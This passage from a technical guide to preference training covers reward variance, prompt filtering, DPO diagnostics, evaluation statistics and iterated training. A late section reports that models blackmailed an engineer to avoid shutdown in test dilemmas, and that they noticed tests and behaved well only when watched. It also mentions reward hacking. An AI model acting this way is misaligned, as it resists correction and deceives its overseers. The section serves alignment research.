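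Their result covers policy-gradient methods, the kind of reinforcement learning normally used in RLHF. In these methods, the further a response scores above or below average, the more training raises or lowers its probability. The ordinary DPO loss, by contrast, uses only the order of the two responses.

### Reward variance

For one prompt, let $V$ be the average score of the target model's responses. The reward variance is

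$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-V)^2\big],$$

which is also half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. Responses that the model hardly ever writes contribute almost nothing, so the same reward model can have high variance for one target model and low variance for another.

Suppose a model gives two answers to a prompt equally often, and the second is better. One reward model scores them 0.50 and 0.52. Each score is 0.01 from the mean, so the variance is 0.0001. Another scores them 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.09. Both reward models are perfectly accurate, since they score the better answer higher, but the second model's scores have 900 times the variance.

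The softmax function shows why this matters. If $s_i$ is the number the model feeds into the softmax for response $i$, and $p_i$ is the resulting probability, then

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_i} = p_i\,(r_i - V).$$

When every likely response scores close to $V$, all these slopes are close to zero, so the objective is nearly flat. In the example, the slopes are ±0.005 with the first reward model and ±0.15 with the second. If training adjusts $s_1$ and $s_2$ directly, it takes 30 times as long with the first reward model as with the second to reach any given probability of the better answer.

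Razin and colleagues showed that a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective are also small. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is 900 times smaller, this minimum time is about 10 times as long.

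The penalty for drifting from the reference model also limits how much training can change the model. With a penalty strength of 0.05, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^{0.02/0.05}\approx1.5$ under the first reward model, so the model would still choose the worse answer 40% of the time. Under the second reward model, it would almost never choose the worse answer.

Multiplying the first reward model's scores by 30 would make the two reward models identical in this example. In practice, it also multiplies the noise from estimating the gradient with a few samples. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling did not change their results. GRPO rescales automatically because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores within each group of answers, so a scoring error of 0.02 can have as much influence as a real difference of 0.6.

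### Slow training with a perfect ranking

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the scores of a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs written by the target model, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They also made a flattened copy of the true reward by dividing its scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which left the ranking of responses to each prompt unchanged.

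| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the target model's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the target model's pairs only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback pairs only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Each reward model's scores are scaled so that their total variance over all prompts and responses is 1. A variance of 0.26 between responses to the same prompt is therefore only about a quarter of the total. The rest is variation between prompts, which can't teach the model which response to prefer.

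Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. During roughly the first pass through the prompts, one of the less accurate models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

After one epoch, reward variance correlated with the improvement in true reward at 0.83, while accuracy on the target model's responses correlated at −0.28. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers deliberately flattened. When they repeated the experiment with a 1B Pythia model, the correlation for variance fell to 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly than either measure alone in both experiments, at 0.94 and 0.89.

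### Different reward models for different target models

A reward model that gives 1 to a crisp single sentence and 0 to everything else would be useful for training a model that writes such sentences half the time. For the bullet-point model from the sky example, every sampled response would score 0, so training would have no differences in reward to learn from. Razin and colleagues proved that one reward model can train one group of models quickly and another arbitrarily slowly while a second reward model does the reverse, even when all the models start with the same average quality.

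They then trained six language models with four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the increase in true reward.

| Target model | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, after SFT | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, after SFT | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
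| Pythia-2.8B, after SFT | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after SFT | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

Each of the three smallest models had a different best reward model, although the lead for Pythia-1B was within the noise. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best for all three larger models. The best reward model can therefore depend on the target model, but a good one often works well for several targets.

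*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, supports testing a reward model with the model it will train. Its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. This method depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, and Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. The benchmark scores predicted results poorly for training with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. Among 17 reward models used to train the 8B Tulu 3 SFT model, all the decent ones worked about equally well if they shared its starting model and training prompts. Performance dropped sharply when either differed, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. The paper recommends applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading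 the reward model itself.

### Learning the wrong thing quickly

High variance also speeds up training towards a bad goal. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every model in the table, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. But it was the least accurate on the models' responses, and training with it never produced the largest increase in true reward. For Llama-3.2-1B after SFT, training with RM-Gemma-2B raised that reward model's score by 0.90 and the true reward by 0.27. The increases with RM-Tulu-V2-8B were 0.74 and 0.32.

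The solution to the RLHF objective shows how variance and accuracy combine. The ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r}$, where $\lambda=1/\beta$ grows as the penalty on drift gets weaker. For any quality $g$ of a response,

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}(r,g).$$

If $g$ is the reward model's own score, the covariance is the reward variance, so a high variance means that this score can rise fast. If $g$ is true quality, the covariance can be large, zero or negative. Suppose the reward model with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 gives the higher score to the longer answer, but the shorter one is correct. Its variance is still 0.09, but its covariance with correctness (1 or 0) is −0.15. The cautious reward model, which gives the correct answer 0.52 and the other 0.50, has a covariance of +0.005, so training on it improves correctness, but slowly.

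Razin and colleagues note that accuracy still helps. Accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In their experiments, these models also typically reached a given level of true reward with less drift from the starting model. A less accurate reward model is therefore better suited to a short run than to a long one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives another example of the danger. Three reward models did about equally well in best-of-N sampling, but two of them quickly made the model being trained worse under PPO.

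The type of error a reward model makes also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained language models with 13 reward models and found that accuracy measures predicted the results better when they accounted for how much harm an error does. It still calls robust evaluation of reward models an open challenge.

Developers can check for these problems before training. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) recommends sampling about 16 responses from the current model for each of a few hundred prompts and scoring them with both the existing and the proposed reward model. Within each prompt, the developer then calculates the covariance between the change in score and each behaviour of interest, such as length or flattery. A stronger judge's ratings can serve as a measure of quality. The developer can also calculate the reward variance from the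 same samples. The paper advises repeating the check at a later checkpoint, because the incentives can change as the model does.

### Prompts on which every answer scores the same

In mathematics and coding, a program can often mark each answer right or wrong. If the model is right with probability $p$, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.02 at $p=0.02$. At $p=0$ or $p=1$ the variance is zero, so the model can't learn from the reward.

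GRPO also gets no reward signal when all the answers in a group score the same. With $G$ answers per prompt, each correct with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is 0.8% at $p=0.5$ and 85% at $p=0.02$. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that on such prompts, the penalty for drifting from the reference model dominates the update. Sampling until a prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer solves the problem but requires many more samples when $p$ is low. According to a formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), it takes $1/(p(1-p))-1$ answers on average, or 3 at $p=0.5$ and 50 at $p=0.02$.

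In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) filtered prompts by how often the current model answered them correctly in 16 attempts. A 3B Qwen model trained with plain GRPO averaged 26.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. Dropping prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong raised the average to 27.3%, and keeping only prompts with success rates between 0.3 and 0.7 raised it to 30.1%. For a 7B model, the three averages were 39.6%, 39.9% and 41.8%.

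The smaller differences may be noise. Dropping only the all-wrong prompts gave the 3B model 24.9%, and dropping only the all-right ones gave 24.2%, both below plain GRPO. Neither kind of prompt has any reward signal, so it would be odd if removing either kind alone hurt the model but removing both helped.

Bae and colleagues also offer a theorem that the divergence between the starting policy and the ideal one is at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, but it does not hold as stated. At $p=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the divergence is 0.120, below the claimed minimum of 0.125. With $\beta=0.1$, the divergence is largest near $p=0.1$, because a model that is usually wrong must change more to reach the ideal policy. The better argument for prompts of medium difficulty is that the model learns from them faster.

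Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, ran a more careful comparison, with two runs per setting and a separately tuned learning rate for each method. The untrained 1.7B Qwen model got all eight answers wrong on 34% of the 37,970 training prompts and all eight right on 17%. Koyluoglu's method sorts prompts into nine bins by the number of correct answers and keeps an estimate of how much the rewards in each bin currently vary. It mostly picks prompts from the bins with the highest estimates, but occasionally tries the others in case the model has changed. The table shows results with eight prompts per step and eight answers per prompt.

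| Choice of prompts | Accuracy on new problems | Answers generated per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.2% | 64 |
| Filtered once, before training | 41.2% | 64 |
| Bins, updated during training | 42.3% | 64 |
| Discarding uniform groups after sampling (DAPO) | 42.5% | 137 |

This was one of the most favourable settings for the bins. Across ten ways of dividing answers among prompts, they beat random choice by an average of 0.64 points. The share of uniform groups that the method removed did not correlate with the gain. With four answers per prompt, it removed about 55% of them at both four and 32 prompts per step, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points with four prompts and rose by 2.1 points with 32. Steps that mixed several levels of difficulty did better, but when Koyluoglu deliberately increased the mix, accuracy improved much less than expected from this pattern.

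Training mainly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. No choice of prompts helps with problems it never solves. Those need responses from another source, responses the model produces with help, or a scorer that gives partial credit.

Adding random noise to right-or-wrong rewards also increases their variance. *ReDit* (2025) does this, citing Razin and colleagues' theory, and reports faster learning and better results. But independent noise is uncorrelated with quality, so the higher variance doesn't mean the rewards contain more information.

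### Labels from a weak but confident model

In DPO, the size of a score can also indicate how much to trust a label. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained small models (125 million or 500 million parameters) on 30% of a dataset's human labels, then used them to label the remaining pairs for a larger model. The small models agreed with the human labels on only 63–69% of pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data.

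Afzali and colleagues first kept only the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps. They then tried keeping every pair and multiplying its DPO loss by a confidence weight,

$$C = 2\,\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 1,$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the small model's scores for the response it prefers and the other one. A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a gap of 4 gives 0.96.

They measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer above that of its SFT starting point. On three versions of HH-RLHF and two larger models, DPO on all the human labels averaged 68.0%. The most confident 30% of the weak labels gave 68.5%, and confidence weighting gave 72.3%. Weighting also needs no confidence cut-off, and the best cut-off differed between datasets.

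These results come from single runs. The comparison with human labels is also uneven, because each model's SFT stage used the responses that its own set of labels marked as chosen, which gave the models different starting points. The experiment also doesn't show that weak labels are better than human ones, because confident pairs are probably those with a clear difference between the responses, where human labels should be more reliable too. Training on the human labels for the same 30% of pairs, from the same starting point, would show how much of the benefit comes from the labels and how much from the choice of pairs.

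## Testing whether the model learned the intended behaviour

A developer's choices of sources, filters, order and reward models are guesses about one target model until someone tests that model after training. The checks follow the three meanings of "absorb" in order, from fitting to changed answers to clean transfer, and the later checks take more work.

### Reading the training record

To catch likelihood displacement, a developer should record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately, not just the margin. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) did this while training GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF.

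| Passes over the data | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Over 1,000 passes, the chosen responses lost 61 units of log-probability, which made them about $10^{26}$ times less likely, yet a plot of the margin would look like steady progress. Nobody would normally make that many passes, but the chosen responses had already lost 33 units after 100.

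*ACPO* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, found a milder version. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen response rose at first, declined after step 1,000 and ended near +2, while the rejected response's reward fell to about −25. That fall accounted for nearly all of the final margin of 27, although the chosen response was still more likely than before training. In a run like this, the developer can sample answers from checkpoints before and after the decline begins and keep the better checkpoint.

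A developer can detect early in training that chosen responses are becoming less likely. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass kept becoming less likely in each of the next three. After one pass, a developer should therefore count how many chosen responses have become less likely. The average can hide these declines, since it stays flat if half the responses rise by 10 units and half fall by 10. If the sampled answers are also getting worse, the developer can use the remedies for likelihood displacement, such as removing pairs whose responses are too similar or adding an SFT term.

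If the loss drops almost to zero within a few steps, the model may have learned a stylistic shortcut, as in the safety experiments that paired GPT-4o's responses with the target model's own. The remedy is to take both responses from the same source. If the margin rises on the training pairs but falls on held-out ones, the model is probably overfitting and should be trained for fewer passes. The held-out pairs should use prompts that don't appear in the training pairs, because many datasets contain several responses to each prompt.

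### Sampled answers and their noise

Next, the developer samples answers to new prompts and has a judge compare them with the starting model's answers. The judge should see each comparison in both orders, in case it favours whichever answer comes first, and the developer should calculate a length-controlled win rate as well as the raw one. Someone also has to read a few dozen answers, because a collapsed model can still have a high win rate, as Oh and colleagues found.

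If a model wins a share $p$ of $n$ comparisons, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is largest at $p=0.5$. With the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 it is up to 1.8 points, and with 100 prompts up to 5. The difference between two independent win rates is noisier by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so it has a standard error of up to 2.5 points with 805 prompts and 7.1 with 100. Two datasets would have to differ by about 5 points on AlpacaEval 2, or 14 points on a 100-prompt test, before the gap reached two standard errors.

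Testing both models on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the first model alone beats the baseline on 12% of the 805 prompts, and the second alone does on 8%. Their win rates differ by 4 points, and the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{(0.12+0.08-0.04^2)/805}$, or 1.6 points. The gap is 2.5 standard errors, compared with 1.6 if we treated the two win rates as independent.

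Trying many datasets also inflates the best one's score. If ten datasets are equally good and each result has an independent error of 1.8 points, the best of the ten will look about 2.8 points better than average by luck. To avoid this, the developer can choose the winner on one set of prompts and measure it on another.

Detecting rare failures takes far more prompts than detecting common ones. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time will get through 100 test prompts without a failure about once in 20 tries, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%. It takes about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 answers.

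### A fair comparison of two datasets

These calculations cover only the noise from the test. The training runs can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the quality of the data, so a fair comparison needs the following:

1. The same prompts in both datasets, unless the choice of prompts is what the developer wants to test.
2. The same number of pairs and the same number of training steps. A dataset that is 20 times smaller gives 20 times fewer updates in one pass and will usually change the model less, whatever it contains.
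3. A learning rate tuned separately for each dataset, with the same number of attempts and on prompts outside the final test. Pairs with larger gradients need smaller steps, so a shared rate can favour one dataset by accident.
4. At least three random seeds per dataset, because repeated runs on the same data can easily differ by a point.
5. A random subset of the original pool, equal in size to the selected one.

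Comparing a selected dataset, a rival and a random subset in this way might take 18 runs, with four learning rates for each dataset and then two more seeds at its best rate. Pang and colleagues reported that a pass over UltraFeedback took 40 minutes. At 40 minutes each, the 18 runs would take 12 hours on eight H100 processors. Few of the studies described so far met all five conditions.

### Why the nearest test is not enough

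A model can also pass a test because its training data resembled the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in Anthropic's models. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

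| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with safe behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To get the ethical reasoning, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt when sampling answers and removed it before training, much as in methods that train a model on answers it produced with help.

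The last two datasets look equally good on this test. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in an older version of those audits. In every conversation in the advice data, a user faced the dilemma, yet training on this data also changed what the model did when acting by itself with tools. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

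The advice format alone doesn't explain the result. Claude had rewritten each answer in that dataset to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The researchers suspect the answers worked because they taught the model why some actions are better than others, but they acknowledge that they can't fully explain several of their findings. Most of these experiments used SFT, and reinforcement learning showed similar effects, so applying the lesson to DPO pairs is an extrapolation. It would mean favouring chosen responses that give good reasons over ones that merely do the right thing.

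Narrow learning seems to be common. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Evaluators can detect this by changing a detail that should not matter. In one test in *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on documents about the constitution also gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?"

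If such changes alter the behaviour, the remedy is more varied training data. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety conversations that did not need them. This led to a small but significant improvement on the dilemma tests.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was because the model had become much better at noticing tests and then chose the most ethical action. When researchers partly corrected for this by subtracting a direction associated with noticing tests from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on cases like the dilemma tests, which may have made the tests easier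 to recognize, although neither source establishes this.

A developer who cannot alter a model's internal activity can check whether the model remarks on being tested. They can also rewrite test prompts to resemble real use and see whether the failure rate rises. Reading the model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

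In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a fuller set of tests. AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The researchers tested the best methods on the benchmarks the agents had used during development, a held-out benchmark, multi-turn audits, and models up to 4.7 times larger, and they also measured general ability. The gains carried over to all of the new tests and the models largely kept their general ability, so narrow effects are not inevitable.

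### Abilities that should not have changed

Preference training can damage abilities unrelated to the preference pairs. The developer should run the same general tests before and after training and compare each score separately, because an average can hide a large drop in mathematics or coding.

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, tried to predict from the pairs themselves which ones would do such damage. Their method, BALIGN, uses three features:

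- The reference margin is the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, under the model before training. Unlike the implicit margin, it differs between pairs from the start. Large values in either direction count as risky, and for Llama a positive value counts three times as much as a negative one of the same size.
- The length difference is the number of tokens in the chosen response minus the number in the rejected one. Again, large values in either direction count as risky.
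- Word overlap measures how similar the vocabulary of the prompt and chosen response is to that of general test questions, with more weight on rare words.

To test each feature, they sorted HH-RLHF by that feature's risk score, divided the data into fifths, and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth. The first number in the table is the average drop in score, in points, across five tests of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. The second is the increase, also in points, in how often the model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in held-out pairs.

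| Fifth of the data | Reference margin | Length difference | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08, 3.33 | 0.38, 3.20 | 0.95, 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37, 3.46 | 0.82, 2.95 | 1.43, 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52, 4.02 | 1.77, 2.26 | 0.73, 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84, 3.33 | 1.35, 3.20 | 0.84, 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48, 1.75 | 2.19, 3.12 | 0.85, 1.67 |

The pairs with the riskiest reference margins did the most damage, and the model learned little from them. This fits with DPO giving every pair equal weight at the start of training. When the model already strongly favours the chosen response, training on the pair changes the model without teaching it much. If it strongly favours the rejected response, overturning that preference requires a large change. Word overlap predicted how much the model learned but not how much it forgot, which is odd because the paper argues that shared vocabulary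 makes preference training interfere with general abilities.

BALIGN scales the three risk scores to lie between 0 and 1, adds them (with extra weight on word overlap for Qwen) and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals. Scoring takes at most one forward pass over the data. These are the results for Llama on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF:

| Training data | General ability lost | Gain in ranking |
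|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 |

BALIGN prevented 83% of the forgetting, but the random subset prevented 80%, so nearly all of the benefit came from training on less data. The remaining difference of 0.15 points is well within the noise. HumanEval, the coding test, has only 164 problems, which alone gives the five-test average a standard error of up to 0.8 points. The gain in ranking was 3.8 points larger with BALIGN than with the random subset. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.49 points of general ability with all pairs, 0.70 with the random subset and 0.13 with BALIGN.

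Choosing easy pairs did much worse than chance on this measure. Kim and colleagues also tried Selective DPO with 5% of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues kept 50%. Llama lost 5.41 points of general ability, as much as it did with the full dataset.

BALIGN's evaluation measures learning by how the model ranks fixed responses, which tests how well it fits the preference data but not what it writes. The method also measures word overlap with samples from the same five benchmarks used to test general abilities, so it may protect other abilities less well. If general scores drop after training, a developer can first try fewer pairs or a larger $\beta$, then remove pairs with extreme reference margins or length differences. The retest should include an ability that wasn't used to select the pairs.

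### Several rounds on the model's own samples

When a model trains on its own samples for several rounds, each round changes the data for the next. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed where this can lead in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, mainly for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. They found similar behaviour in DPO.

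Consider one prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. Let $q_i$ be the probability that response $i$ beats a random response from the data source. One round of IPO gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(i) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,e^{\,b\,q_i},$$

where $b$ sets the size of the update. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $b$, but it corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the RLHF objective.) Two more settings describe the loop. The share of samples that come from the current model is $\lambda$, and $\alpha$ is how closely the reference model follows the current one. At $\alpha=0$ the developer keeps the original reference model, and at $\alpha=1$ resets it to the latest model every round.

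Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, the original model writes both equally often, and $b=10$. Then $q_A-q_B=0.1$ whatever the mix of samples, so each round adds 1 to the log-odds that the reference model gives A. The table shows the results of repeated rounds.

| $\alpha$ | Final share of answer A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 99.995% |
| 1 | 100% |

With a reference model that resets every round, A's share is 99.3% after five rounds, although four in ten people prefer B. This problem would not show up in the win rate against the original model, which rises from 52.3% after one round towards 55% as B disappears.

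Chen, He and colleagues proved that this collapse happens more generally when preferences get stronger the further apart two responses are in the ranking, as they do under Bradley-Terry. They also argue that adding samples from a diverse outside source cannot fundamentally prevent it. Keeping the original reference model and making smaller updates does limit it. The exact solution for DPO also supports these measures. If every round reaches its optimum and the latest policy becomes the reference model for the next round, three rounds at $\beta=0.1$ lead to the same policy as one round at $\beta=0.033$, so a developer who wants several rounds without extra drift has to raise $\beta$.

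The developer can check for a collapse in variety after every round by sampling 16 answers to each of a fixed set of open-ended prompts and counting how many differ in substance. A falling count is harmless for a question with one right answer, but not for a request for a story.

Preferences that go in a circle cause a different failure. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $0.5+a$. The model should settle on writing all three equally often, but it oscillates forever if

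$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2b^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1.$$

With $a=0.3$ and only the model's own samples ($\lambda=1$), this happens when $b$ exceeds 5.8 for the original reference model and 2.5 for $\alpha=0.9$. If the reference model resets completely, it happens for any $b$. Taking half the samples from a fixed source doubles the first two limits, so outside data helps prevent oscillation.

The paper's experiments simulate these formulas and do not train a language model. Chen, He and colleagues built preferences over four responses from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset and simulated up to 3,000 rounds, far more than any developer would run. Only 118 of the 5,042 sets of preferences they kept contained a cycle, and the cycles may be partly due to comparing each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality. Collapse therefore seems the more likely danger in practice.

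Oscillation can look like progress because each new version can beat the one before it, so a developer should compare every version with all the earlier ones. If version 2 beats version 1 but loses to version 0, the model may be oscillating, and the next round needs the original reference model, a smaller update or more data from a fixed source.
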